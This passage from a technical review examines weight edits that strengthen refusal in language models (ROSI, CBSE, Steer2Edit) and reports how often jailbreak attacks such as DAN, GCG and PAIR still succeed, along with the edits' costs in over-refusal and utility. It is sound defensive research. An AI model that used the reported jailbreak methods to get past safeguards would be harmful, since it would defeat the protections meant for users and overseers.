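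Most models lost very little benign compliance, but the two smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, lost more. (The paper prints Llama's loss as 3.9 points, but the values before and after give 3.3.) Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that the small models still gained more refusal than they lost compliance. Qwen2.5 0.5B gained 8.9 points of refusal and lost 7.2 points of compliance.

That comparison gives harmful and harmless requests equal weight, but most users ask for harmless things. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. At the measured rates, the edit to Qwen2.5 0.5B would prevent about one more harmful answer, but also about 71 harmless ones. Few operators of a general-purpose assistant would accept that, though it depends on how bad the harmful answer would be. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same calculation gives about 0.4 harmful answers and 10 harmless ones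 prevented, and the edit also makes jailbreaks much less successful.

### How many layers need the edit

The standard version of ROSI edits every layer. To test whether this is necessary, Abu Shairah and colleagues edited only some of the layers in Yi 6B and Qwen2.5 3B, starting with the layer that had supplied the refusal direction and gradually widening the block around it. Editing the source layer alone brought only modest gains. Refusal rose as the block grew and levelled off once it covered about 30% to 40% of the model, or 10 to 13 layers in a 32-layer model.

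The team concludes that only a limited number of layers contribute to safety. A simpler possible explanation for the plateau is that the edits made by then are together enough to bring refusal close to its maximum. The refusal rate cannot go above 100%, and Yi 6B reaches 99.5% with every layer edited, so the curve has to flatten somewhere.

In a second test, the team chose the same number of layers at random, ten times for each number. Average refusal followed a similar curve, but individual runs varied widely. In one run, Yi 6B reached 100% refusal with half of its layers edited. This suggests that editing a good choice of layers could produce more refusal than editing all of them, although the best of ten runs is bound to look somewhat better than it would on new prompts. The wide variation would make sense if some edited matrices push the model away from refusal, which the arithmetic allows.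 Checking that would require measuring the sign of $w^\top x$ in each layer.

### Where the direction can come from

The method needs very little data. On Qwen2.5 3B, a direction computed from a single pair of prompts raised harm refusal from 89.8% to 99.1%. With 10 to 100 pairs, refusal ranged from 96.6% to 99.5%, and more pairs did not consistently help.

The unedited model's refusal rate is 89.8% in this test but 99.5% in the main results, and Abu Shairah and colleagues do not explain the difference. The edited model scores about the same in both, so ROSI raised the refusal rate by either about ten percentage points or almost nothing, depending on the baseline.

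Directions also transfer between languages. The team translated its prompts into Arabic and tried every combination of languages for extracting the direction and testing the model. In Llama 3.2 1B, the English direction raised Arabic refusal from 71.8% to 86.7%, slightly more than the Arabic direction did (84.7%). The gap was much larger in Yi 6B, where the English direction raised Arabic refusal from 34.6% to 77.8% and the Arabic direction raised it to only 50.9%. Wang and colleagues also found, using activation steering, that English directions work in other languages. When a model has weak safety training in a language, English prompts may yield a better direction than prompts in that language.

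The most surprising transfer is between models. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B have residual streams of the same width, so a direction from one fits into the other. The table gives attack success rates:

| Edited model | Attack | No edit | Own direction | Other model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | DAN | 32.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | WildJailbreak | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | DAN | 42.0% | 21.7% | 28.7% |
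| Qwen2.5 32B | WildJailbreak | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |

Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned a clearer representation of safety, which would explain why its direction worked so well in the smaller one. But two separately trained models have no obvious reason to use the same coordinates for the same concept. The comparison also lacks a random direction of the same length as a control, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the shared direction and how much from a change to the model that happens to disrupt jailbreaks.

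### Editing before or after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal, so it matters whether safety injection comes before or after fine-tuning. Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They used LoRA and SafeLoRA, a variant that restricts weight updates in some layers to protect safety.

| Procedure | Harm refusal |
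|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.8% |
| LoRA | 82.7% |
| LoRA, then ROSI | 85.5% |
| ROSI, then LoRA | 98.6% |
| SafeLoRA | 95.5% |
| SafeLoRA, then ROSI | 98.9% |
| ROSI, then SafeLoRA | 100.0% |

ROSI barely changed Llama 2 7B's score before fine-tuning, since the model already refused 99.8% of the requests. But after LoRA training, the edited model kept nearly all of its refusal, while the unedited one lost 17 points. Evidently, two models with almost identical refusal rates can differ a lot in how much refusal they lose during fine-tuning. This result is more encouraging than that of Glass and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning removed most of the effect of edits that suppress refusal. However, it comes from one model and one dataset, and Llama 2 7B is the safest of the nine models in the main test.

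As a repair after LoRA, ROSI recovered less than three of the lost points. The choice of direction may partly explain this. Chhabra and colleagues compared two directions in a medical fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, one extracted from the fine-tuned model and one from the original chat model. They added each at the same single layer with the update $\alpha\, r r^\top W$, without restricting it to a subspace. The fine-tuned model's direction lowered the success rate of the GCG attack from 31 to 25, while the original model's direction lowered it to 4. However, the original model's direction slightly raised the success rate of one of the other attacks, from 1.4 to 2.8. If the original model is still available, its direction is therefore worth trying when repairing a fine-tuned version.

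### Restoring refusal in uncensored models

The Dolphin models are a harder test. Their developer fine-tuned them to comply with all kinds of requests, so harmful and harmless prompts produce similar activations. In the Dolphin version of Qwen2.5 3B, the two sets of activations overlap heavily, and subtracting their means gives a direction that has little to do with safety.

Abu Shairah and colleagues solve this with a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the user's request. The prompt tells the model to refuse anything harmful and to begin each refusal with "I am sorry" or "I can't". This separates the two groups of activations, so the team can extract a useful direction. They then edit the weights and remove the prompt before testing. The table compares this procedure with one that omits the prompt during both extraction and testing.

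| Dolphin 3.0 version | Measure | No edit | ROSI, safety prompt during extraction | ROSI, no safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Harm refusal | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | DAN attack success | 90.3% | 65.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Harm refusal | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | DAN attack success | 90.3% | 44.0% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm refusal | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
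| Llama 3.1 8B | DAN attack success | 90.3% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Mistral 24B | Harm refusal | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |
| Mistral 24B | DAN attack success | 80.7% | 64.3% | 84.0% |

With the safety prompt, harm refusal rose by 22 to 36 points, and benign compliance stayed above 99% in all four models. Without the prompt, refusal fell in three models and rose only in the Llama 3.1 8B version. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest this may be because the uncensoring had not completely erased that model's safety signal.

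Without the prompt, the Qwen version refused fewer plain harmful requests than before, yet the DAN jailbreak also succeeded much less often. Attack success on HarmBench fell as well, from 52.8% to 32.2%. The two measures use different prompts and judges, so one of them may reflect something other than refusal.

The edited Llama 3.1 8B version has the widest gap between the measures. It refused every plain harmful request in the CatQA test set, and Abu Shairah and colleagues describe it as fully re-aligned. But DAN still succeeded 82.3% of the time, the highest rate among the four models after the edit. The model also gave harmful answers to 14.3% of the plain harmful requests in another test set, WildGuardTest, so its perfect score on such requests holds only for one test set and one judge.

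By comparison, DAN succeeded against Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B only 0.3% of the time before any edit. Meta's post-training had evidently given that model a resistance to jailbreaks that a single direction did not restore in the Dolphin version. The team recommends ROSI only as an addition to other defences, such as separate models that screen requests and answers, and notes that higher-rank updates might capture more of what safety involves.

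### What the utility tests can miss

Abu Shairah and colleagues tested utility on six benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, two versions of ARC, BoolQ and TruthfulQA. In the nine ordinary chat models, the average score changed by between −0.8 and +1.4 points. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell by more than two points in four models, with the largest loss in Qwen2.5 0.5B (67.6% to 63.2%). TruthfulQA scores rose in all nine models, so the averages partly hide such losses.

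The Dolphin models were similarly stable when the team used the safety prompt. Without it, the Llama 3.2 1B version lost 5.2 points on MMLU and 7.4 on the easier version of ARC, so an edit along a poor direction can noticeably hurt performance. The Mistral 24B version's ARC scores are weak evidence of stability because they had little room to fall. Before the edit, it scored only 26.6% and 22.1% on the two versions of ARC, about what guessing among four options would achieve, although it scored 72.5% on MMLU.

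These benchmarks are mainly multiple-choice, so a model can score well on them even if its writing is incoherent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used activation steering to give Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B six personas, such as "humorous" or "evil", and had a judge model rate the coherence of the answers. For five of the six personas, MMLU fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the answers were incoherent.

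ROSI changed MMLU by +0.1 points in the same Qwen model and by −0.4 in the same Llama model. Both changes are within the range in which Izawa and colleagues found incoherent text, so the MMLU scores cannot rule out that ROSI damages these models. They don't show that it does, since ROSI's pushes may be much weaker and steering towards a persona is a different task.

Chhabra and colleagues report that their edit preserves "general coherence", but they measured accuracy on five benchmarks (including HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC) rather than coherence itself.

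Benign compliance and the harm refusal rate use longer written answers, but neither measures the quality of the text. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses a judge that would catch incoherent answers, because it sorts each answer into one of four categories, with separate labels for refusals, fluent but off-topic text, and gibberish. Running this judge on ROSI's outputs would show how much of the edited Yi 6B's 99.5% refusal rate comes from answers in which the model actually declines the request.

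## Strengthening selected attention heads and neurons

ROSI edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream, although some may have little to do with refusal. Two methods from one research group at the University of California San Diego edit only the parts that appear to matter. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) introduced circuit-based safety editing (CBSE), which multiplies the output of selected parts by a fixed factor. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each part its own rank-one update.

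The components to be strengthened are attention heads and MLP neurons. Each head $h$ has its own slice $W^O_h$ of the attention output matrix and adds $W^O_h z_h$ to the residual stream, where $z_h$ is a weighted sum of value vectors from the context. Each neuron $j$ is one component of the MLP's hidden vector. It adds $a_j w_j$ to the residual stream, where $a_j$ is its activation and $w_j$ is column $j$ of the down-projection. Researchers can compare either output vector with a refusal direction. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons.

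### How CBSE chooses what to strengthen

Chu and colleagues start from 51 pairs of prompts that differ only in a small change of wording. In one pair, for example, the first prompt is a request for instructions on making a bomb from everyday items, and the second is the same request with "model" in place of "bomb".

Harmful detection heads are those whose attention moves to the harmful word. Let $A_h(x)_t$ be the attention that head $h$ pays from the last token of prompt $x$ to position $t$, and let $T$ be the positions where the two prompts differ. The detection score is

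$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Big(A_h(x_{\text{harm}})_t - A_h(x_{\text{neut}})_t\Big)\right]$$

where the average runs over the pairs. If a head gives 12% of its attention to "bomb" and 2% to "model", this pair contributes 0.10.

For the other two kinds of component, the model first answers both prompts. Chu and colleagues average the residual stream at each layer over the tokens of each answer and subtract, which gives a refusal direction $d_\ell$. It differs from the direction of Arditi and colleagues, who read activations before the answer begins. Refusal heads are those whose average output $\bar o_h$, while the model answers a harmful prompt, points most strongly along this direction:

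$$c_h = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar o_h(y_{\text{harm}}) \cdot d_\ell\big]$$

With the direction (4, 3) from the earlier example, a head whose average output is (2, 1) scores 11 and one whose average output is (−1, 1) scores −1. Safety neurons are the neurons that score highest on the same formula, using the neuron's average output instead of the head's. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already developed a way to find safety neurons. A neuron processes one token position at a time and cannot compare words, so Chu and colleagues assume that it strengthens a signal that attention has already added to the stream.

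The edit doubles the output weights of the top 3% of detection heads and the top 3% of refusal heads, and multiplies those of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. In Llama 3 8B, it changes about 31 heads of each kind and 4,600 neurons. *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, by Chu, Sun and Weng, used an earlier version of the edit that scaled only the heads.

Doubling a head's output changes it from (2, 1) to (4, 2), which doubles its refusal component along with everything else the head writes. Because scaling adds no new direction to the model, CBSE can only amplify what the model learned in training, including functions of the same heads that are unrelated to refusal.

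### Do the parts form a circuit?

Chu and colleagues propose that detection heads identify the harm, safety neurons then strengthen the signal, and refusal heads turn it into a refusal. They tested this on six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

In one test, switching off up to 5% of the heads, starting with the strongest detection heads, sharply reduced how much the refusal heads contributed to refusal. Switching off random heads barely changed this contribution, while switching off safety neurons had an even larger effect than switching off detection heads.

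A second test used activation patching, which copies part of one run of the model into another. The team ran the model on a harmful prompt but replaced the detection heads' output with their output on the paired harmless prompt. Suppose the refusal heads contribute 10 on the harmful prompt and 2 on the harmless one. If patching lowers their contribution from 10 to 7.6, it closes 30% of the gap. Across five models, this forward effect ranged from 19.5% (Qwen3 4B) to 34.6% (Mistral 7B). The reverse test, which copied the harmful output into the harmless run, closed 39.4% to 70.6% of the gap.

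Llama 3 8B was the exception, with a forward effect of 0.7% and a backward effect of 18.2%. Chu and colleagues suggest that its route from detection to refusal may be more diffuse or partly bypass these heads. The total gap was also much smaller in this model, so percentages of it are less reliable.

Yet Llama 3 was also the model that depended most on the selected components. Switching off the top 1% of them reduced the share of GCG attacks that it answered safely from 75% to 2%, compared with a drop from 54% to only 40% in Llama 2 7B. The components can evidently be essential to refusal in Llama 3 without forming the proposed chain. This test had no random control, but general damage to the model is unlikely to explain answers that a harm detector flags as harmful.

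The selected heads also respond to harmless prompts. In Qwen3, the refusal heads' signal on neutral prompts was 27% of its level on harmful ones. In Llama 2 it was 63%, so doubling these heads also strengthens refusal on harmless requests.

### Different models need different parts

Chu and colleagues scaled each part separately to see which ones matter. The table gives the safety rate under the ADV-LLM attack. This rate is the share of attacked prompts that Llama Guard judges the model to have answered safely (100% minus the attack success rate).

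| Model | No edit | Detection heads | Refusal heads | Safety neurons | Both kinds of head | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 37% | 54% | 23% | 89% | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 79% | 57% | 44% | 92% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 26% | 16% | 12% | 48% | 68% |
| Guanaco 7B | 10% | 17% | 26% | 44% | 41% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% | 4% | 4% | 41% | 12% | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8% | 50% | 15% | 42% | 19% | 29% |

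Chu and colleagues conclude that the three parts complement each other, which is true of Llama 2, Mistral and Guanaco. In Qwen2.5, scaling the neurons produces nearly all of the gain, and scaling the heads as well adds two points. In Llama 3, adding the neurons reverses most of the gain from scaling the heads. Qwen3 does best with detection heads alone. Even two Qwen models need different edits, so anyone who applies the standard recipe to a new model should test the parts separately first.

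The permanent edit uses the best combination for each model. For Llama 3, that is the heads without the neurons.

### Attacks on the edited models

An attack prepared for the original model may fail on an edited one just because the weights have changed. Chu and colleagues therefore also reran GCG from scratch against each edited model. This test is more relevant for open-weight models, since attackers can download the edited weights. The table gives safety rates before and after the edit.

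| Model | GCG, prepared for the original | GCG, regenerated | PAIR | AutoDAN-HGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72 → 99 | 77 → 98 | 94 → 96 | 99 → 99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55 → 95 | 53 → 87 | 86 → 94 | 99 → 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 → 87 | 36 → 62 | 2 → 34 | 3 → 70 |
| Guanaco 7B | 6 → 45 | 10 → 18 | 0 → 6 | 2 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 → 89 | 30 → 70 | 4 → 20 | 4 → 93 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53 → 100 | 53 → 89 | 48 → 94 | 82 → 100 |

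The average safety rate rose by about 44 points against the old attacks. Regenerating the attacks removed more than a third of that gain. Llama 3 lost almost nothing, while Mistral and Guanaco lost about 25 points each.

In the paper's main result, the edit raises the average rate under regenerated attacks from 43.2% to 69.7%, a gain of 26.5 points. The per-model rates in the table, however, average 70.7% after the edit, a gain of 27.5 points. The difference appears to come from Qwen3, which has 89% in one of the paper's tables and 83% in another for the same test. With 83%, the average is 69.7%.

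Amplification did little to protect Guanaco, a fine-tune of the first Llama model, against PAIR, which still succeeded against the edited version 94% of the time. Before the edit, Guanaco gave safe answers to only 64% of plain harmful prompts, compared with 99% or 100% for the other five models, so there was less refusal to strengthen.

### Are the costs "modest"?

Chu and colleagues call the rise in perplexity "modest" and use the same word for most of the rise in over-refusal. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and over-refusal on 1,000 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from OR-Bench.

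| Model | OR-Bench prompts refused | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8% → 45.3% | 66.6% → 63.1% | 10.05 → 10.85 | 8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.4% → 64.2% | 47.6% → 43.9% | 11.62 → 18.35 | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% → 48.3% | 59.1% → 55.8% | 9.90 → 10.90 | 10% |
| Guanaco 7B | 19.7% → 26.2% | 33.8% → 33.7% | 10.51 → 11.70 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.8% → 28.0% | 74.0% → 71.3% | 9.41 → 13.00 | 38% |
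| Qwen3 4B | 26.1% → 35.9% | 72.6% → 69.2% | 13.07 → 15.94 | 22% |

Calling the rise in perplexity "modest" is fair for Llama 3, Mistral and Guanaco, but hard to defend for Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Llama 2's perplexity rose by 58%, meaning that the geometric mean probability it assigned to the correct next token fell from 8.6% to 5.4%. Because this is perplexity on human text, a rise that large is a real sign of damage.

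The benchmarks show a similar split. The paper reports an average loss of 1.7 percentage points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, but the average calculated from its scores is 2.0. Qwen2.5 had larger losses of 7.7 points on PIQA and 5.4 on WinoGrande, but lost under three on MMLU. Llama 3's MMLU score matches the one Chu and colleagues report elsewhere for the edit with safety neurons, so the model's safety and utility figures may come from different edits.

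Over-refusal rose by 6 to 17 points in five of the models. Mistral refused one and a half times as many harmless prompts after the edit as before. In Llama 2, the rate fell by 5 points, which Chu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the edit helps the model distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. But they counted refusals by phrase matching, which can count incoherent answers as compliance. Llama 2 also had by far the largest rise in perplexity, so someone would need to read its answers before calling the lower rate an improvement.

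The same doubt applies to the safety rates. A human annotator read 100 answers to GCG attacks and rated 94% of the edited models' answers safe, compared with 68% for the originals. This is good evidence that the edited models give less harmful help, but the annotator was instructed to count incoherent and off-topic answers as safe. For Guanaco, Llama Guard classified 88% of the edited model's answers to plain harmful prompts as safe, but only 61% contained a phrase from a list of typical refusal wording. The list includes common words such as "However" and "Instead", so the share of real refusals may be lower.

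A scaling factor that is safe for one model family can destroy refusal in another. Chu and colleagues scaled the top 3% of both kinds of head by 3.0 instead of 2.0, without editing any neurons. Under the GCG attack, the safety rate fell from 85% to 5% in Llama 2, from 54% to 8% in Qwen2.5 and from 94% to 9% in Qwen3. It fell only from 99% to 86% in Llama 3, and rose from 28% to 59% in Guanaco. At 4.0, the rate was below 10% in all six models. It is unclear why the rate falls, since harm detectors usually classify broken text as safe.

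MMLU scores give some idea of the accompanying damage. Scaling the detection heads by 3.0 while keeping the refusal heads at 2.0 lowered Qwen3's score from 72.6% to 43.5%. The same change left Qwen2.5 at 71.6%, less than three points below its original score.

### Steer2Edit's update in three steps

Sun and colleagues derive a separate update for each component instead of scaling its whole output. They start with two steering vectors $v$ in every layer, one for attention and one for the MLP. Each vector is that part's average output when the model refuses harmful prompts, minus its average output when the model answers harmless ones.

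Let $W$ be the output weights of one head or one neuron, and $h$ its input. The update has the form

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, u k^\top$$

so the derivation has to find an output direction $u$, an input direction $k$ and a strength $\lambda$.

For the output direction, Sun and colleagues require that the update change the output only along $v$. Take any vector $z$ perpendicular to $v$. For every input $h$, we then need

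$$z^\top \Delta W h = \lambda\,(z^\top u)(k^\top h) = 0$$

Since $k^\top h$ is nonzero for some inputs, $z^\top u$ must be zero for every such $z$. So $u$ must be parallel to the steering vector $v$, which gives $u = \hat v$, where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1.

For the input direction, they want the update to act most on inputs for which the component already writes towards refusal. The amount it already writes is $v^\top W h$, and the update changes this by an amount proportional to $k^\top h$. With $k = W^\top v$, the two are the same number for every input, so their correlation is perfect. Scaled to length 1, this gives

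$$\hat k = \frac{W^\top v}{\lVert W^\top v\rVert}$$

The result is a constant times $\hat v \hat v^\top W$, which is the exact reverse of removing a direction. ROSI resembles this but does not use it.

The strength depends on how well the component's average output agrees with the steering vector. If $\mu$ is the average input, the score is the cosine

$$g = \cos(v, W\mu)$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Sun and colleagues then choose all the strengths $\lambda_i$ together to maximise

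$$\sum_i g_i\lambda_i - \rho\sum_i\left(\beta|\lambda_i| + \frac{1-\beta}{2}\lambda_i^2\right)$$

The first sum rewards strong edits to components with high scores. The penalty on $|\lambda_i|$ sets weak edits to exactly zero, and the penalty on $\lambda_i^2$ stops the others from growing without limit. (The paper writes $\alpha$ for $\beta$.) For a positive $\lambda_i$, setting the derivative to zero gives

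$$g_i - \rho\beta - \rho(1-\beta)\lambda_i = 0$$

which has a positive solution only if $g_i$ is greater than $\rho\beta$. The negative case is the mirror image, and in between the best choice is zero. Together, these cases give a rule called soft thresholding:

$$\lambda_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\beta,\, 0)}{\rho(1-\beta)}$$

If $\rho = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$, both within the range the team searched for heads in Llama 2, the threshold is 0.16 and the denominator is 0.04.

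| Score $g$ | Distance above threshold | Strength $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.14 | 3.5 |
| 0.10 | none | 0 |
| −0.20 | 0.04 | −1 |

The edit strongly changes the first component, leaves the second unchanged, and weakens the third, whose average output opposes refusal. Raising $\rho$ to 0.25 would lower the first component's strength to 2 and the third's to 0. The paper calls $\rho$ a budget, but a larger value means less editing.

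The average push from an edit is $\lambda\,\hat k^\top\mu$ along $\hat v$. Both $\lambda$ and $\hat k^\top\mu$ always have the same sign as $g$, so their product is never negative. Every edited component therefore pushes towards refusal on average, which ROSI's mean row cannot guarantee. An edit can still push away from refusal on a single prompt.

Sun and colleagues tested the design by changing one element at a time. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with safety measured as the average refusal rate under GCG and ADV-LLM:

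| Version | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.2% | 28.0% |
| $k$ set to the average input | 87.9% | 21.8% |
| Same number of components, hard cutoff | 41.3% | 18.6% |
| Score without normalisation | 15.4% | 4.5% |
| No sparsity ($\beta = 0$) | 0.05% | 6.3% |

In the second row, setting $k$ to the average input makes the push more nearly constant, much like ordinary steering. Safety stays almost the same, but utility is 6 points lower. In Mistral 7B, the same change raised safety by 4 points and lowered utility by 6. Letting the push depend on the input therefore seems to protect ordinary abilities more than it increases refusal. The last two versions probably fail because they edit far too strongly. Without normalisation, for instance, large activations directly produce large values of $\lambda$.

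### What "17.2% at matched utility" means

Sun and colleagues ran their main safety tests on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They measured utility as average accuracy on GSM8K (maths), CodeMMLU (programming) and CommonsenseQA. They compared the edit with the activation steering methods RepEngineering, CAA and ODESteer.

Stronger steering raises refusal and lowers utility, so varying the strength of each steering method traces a curve on a graph of safety against utility. An edited model gives a single point, and its advantage is the vertical distance to the curve at the same utility. Sun and colleagues report that this advantage is up to 17.2% for safety, but they don't show the calculation, so it is unclear which model and level of utility the figure refers to.

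Matched utility here means the same utility as a steered model, not the original model. In Llama 2 7B, the edit raised average safety from 49.9% to 88.2%, but utility fell from 35.5% to 28.0%, a loss of about a fifth. The paper's claim that the edit raises refusal "without sacrificing downstream utility" is therefore wrong for this model.

Tests on other models cover both sides of the comparison. Each cell lists safety, then utility, and the steering column uses the strength with the highest safety.

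| Model | Original | Activation steering | Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 66.6 / 51.8 | 79.4 / 37.9 | 97.0 / 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9 / 76.6 | 85.4 / 76.0 | 98.2 / 76.0 |
| DREAM-7B | 51.5 / 33.8 | 79.5 / 1.3 | 88.0 / 18.8 |

The comparison is cleanest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images, because the edited and steered versions have identical utility. The edited version is 12.8 points safer, and its utility is almost the same as the original model's. For Llama 2 70B, the edit is 17.6 points safer than steering at roughly similar utility, but both versions lose more than a quarter of the original model's utility. Milder steering of Llama 2 70B reached 78.9% safety with 48.1% utility, which many operators would prefer. DREAM-7B generates text by a different process (diffusion), and its maths score fell from 15.2% to 0.6% after the edit.

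Steer2Edit's advantage is smaller against steering methods that also select components. On Llama 2 7B, AUSteer, which amplifies selected units at run time, reached 77.2% safety with 30.2% utility. Steer2Edit scored 11 points higher on safety and 2 points lower on utility. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison cannot separate the effect of editing weights from that of choosing better components. Steer2Edit has three settings to tune on validation data, while basic steering has one, so some of its lead over basic steering may come from the larger search.

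Over-refusal rates are the clearest evidence that the edit is selective. On a hard set of OR-Bench prompts, the original Llama 2 7B refused 60.1% and the edited model refused 66.4%. Steering with a similar over-refusal rate (65.8%) reached 60.5% safety, nearly 28 points lower than the edit.

The team tested coherence directly only during tuning, when it ran a quick check on 20 short prompts and discarded settings that produced repetitive or meaningless answers.

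### Where each method assumes refusal sits

Both methods assume that a small share of components controls refusal, but they find those components in different places. CBSE edits detection heads in the early and middle layers, as well as neurons and refusal heads in later layers. Steer2Edit makes its strongest safety edits to a few attention heads, mostly in late layers, and gives nearly all neurons an edit strength of zero.

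The threshold may explain part of this difference. For neurons in Llama 2, the final search used settings that require a cosine of at least 0.245 with the steering vector. A random vector in this model's 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016, so very few neurons are likely to qualify. CBSE scales thousands of neurons, which can have a large combined effect even if each is only weakly aligned. However, Sun and colleagues also edited the neurons alone at various settings and gained much less safety than with the heads, so the threshold is probably not the whole explanation.

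Steer2Edit's map of late heads comes from Llama 2 and Mistral, where CBSE also gained more from the heads than from the neurons. The map might differ for Qwen2.5, where most of CBSE's gain came from the neurons.

Other research gives MLPs a larger role than Steer2Edit does. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 chat models of 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. After each attention and MLP step, the researchers measured how far the residual stream had shifted towards words typical of refusal, and compared harmful with harmless prompts. MLPs contributed more to this shift than attention in all 18 models, mostly in late layers. Attention outputs, especially in early layers, were better than MLP outputs for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. These results support CBSE's detection heads and safety neurons but suggest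 a smaller role for refusal heads. They need not contradict Steer2Edit's results, because strengthening a head can change what later MLPs write. When Weng and colleagues altered early attention but restored the later MLP outputs, much of the effect on refusal disappeared.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, moved weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In a Qwen-based pair, the model refused 19 of 30 harmful prompts in one test set after receiving the MLP weights, and 5 after receiving the attention weights. But this comparison favours MLPs, which have about four times as many parameters as attention in Llama 3.1 8B. The most effective block of MLPs was in layers 8 to 11 of 28, and in the same layers of a 32-layer Llama pair. These layers are much earlier than those containing Steer2Edit's heads.

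Two studies also raise doubts about whether editing a few components is enough to strengthen refusal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports that reproducing most or all of the effect of refusal steering took 28% to 48% of the components in four models, far more than the few per cent that CBSE scales. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), replacing the output of the single most influential head in a Llama model reversed only 3 of 49 mistaken refusals. Both results suggest that many other components contribute to refusal in the unedited model. They don't rule out a small edit that works, since CBSE doubles dozens of heads at once.

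The most obvious gap is the lack of safety results for CBSE or Steer2Edit on Gemma. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) locates the heads most aligned with a shared refusal direction in the last fifth of the layers in its Llama and Qwen models, but from about 12% to 60% of the way through its Gemma model. CBSE and Steer2Edit choose heads by score rather than by layer, so they could in principle adapt to this difference, but nobody has shown that the same settings would work on Gemma.

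## Weight edits from paired prompts and from pairs of models

ROSI, CBSE and Steer2Edit use a refusal direction to decide what to change. Other edits don't use one. Some compare how active the parts of a model are on two matched sets of prompts, and others subtract one trained model's weights from another's.

### Rescaling the weights that respond to a bad instruction

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) want a model to stop obeying instructions to lie or give sexist answers; they do not target harmful requests. For lying, they take 25 general-knowledge questions (or 24 true/false statements) and present each once with an order to answer falsely (set $F$) and once with an order to answer truthfully (set $T$).

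They then measure how active each input channel of a weight matrix is. Channel $j$ is the $j$-th number in the matrix's input, which multiplies column $j$. Its average activity over a set of prompts $P$ is

$$\bar n_j^P = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \lVert X_p[:,j] \rVert_2$$

where $X_p[:,j]$ lists the channel's values at all tokens of prompt $p$. The contrast between the two sets is

$$c_j = \frac{r\,\bar n_j^F - \bar n_j^T}{1+r}$$

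Here $r$ sets how selective the edit is. The contrast is positive only if the channel is more than $1/r$ times as active when the model is told to lie as when it is told to tell the truth. For lying, $r = 0.37$, so $1/r$ is about 2.7.

Each weight gets the score $s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,c_j$. The edit selects the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix and multiplies them by $1 + \alpha$. An $\alpha$ of $-0.5$ halves them, $-1$ sets them to zero, and $-1.25$ reverses their sign and shrinks them to a quarter of their size.

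Take a single row of three weights, with $r = 0.37$ and $\alpha = -1.25$, and suppose that the edit may select only one of them:

| Weight | Activity, order to lie | Activity, order to be truthful | Contrast | Score | Weight after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −0.125 |
| 2.0 | 10 | 8 | −3.14 | −6.28 | 2.0 |
| −1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −1.0 |

The edit selects the smallest weight. The second channel is the most active one when the model is told to lie, but it is almost as active when the model is told to be truthful, so it probably serves a general function that the model depends on. When the team ranked weights by size and activity under only one condition, instead of comparing the two, perplexity at least doubled.

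The 4% figure overstates the size of the edit, because only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights are in channels with a positive contrast and most of the other selected weights are close to zero. Editing only the positive-score weights gave the same honesty as the full edit (85.0%), while editing only the other selected weights gave 65.1%, close to the unedited models.

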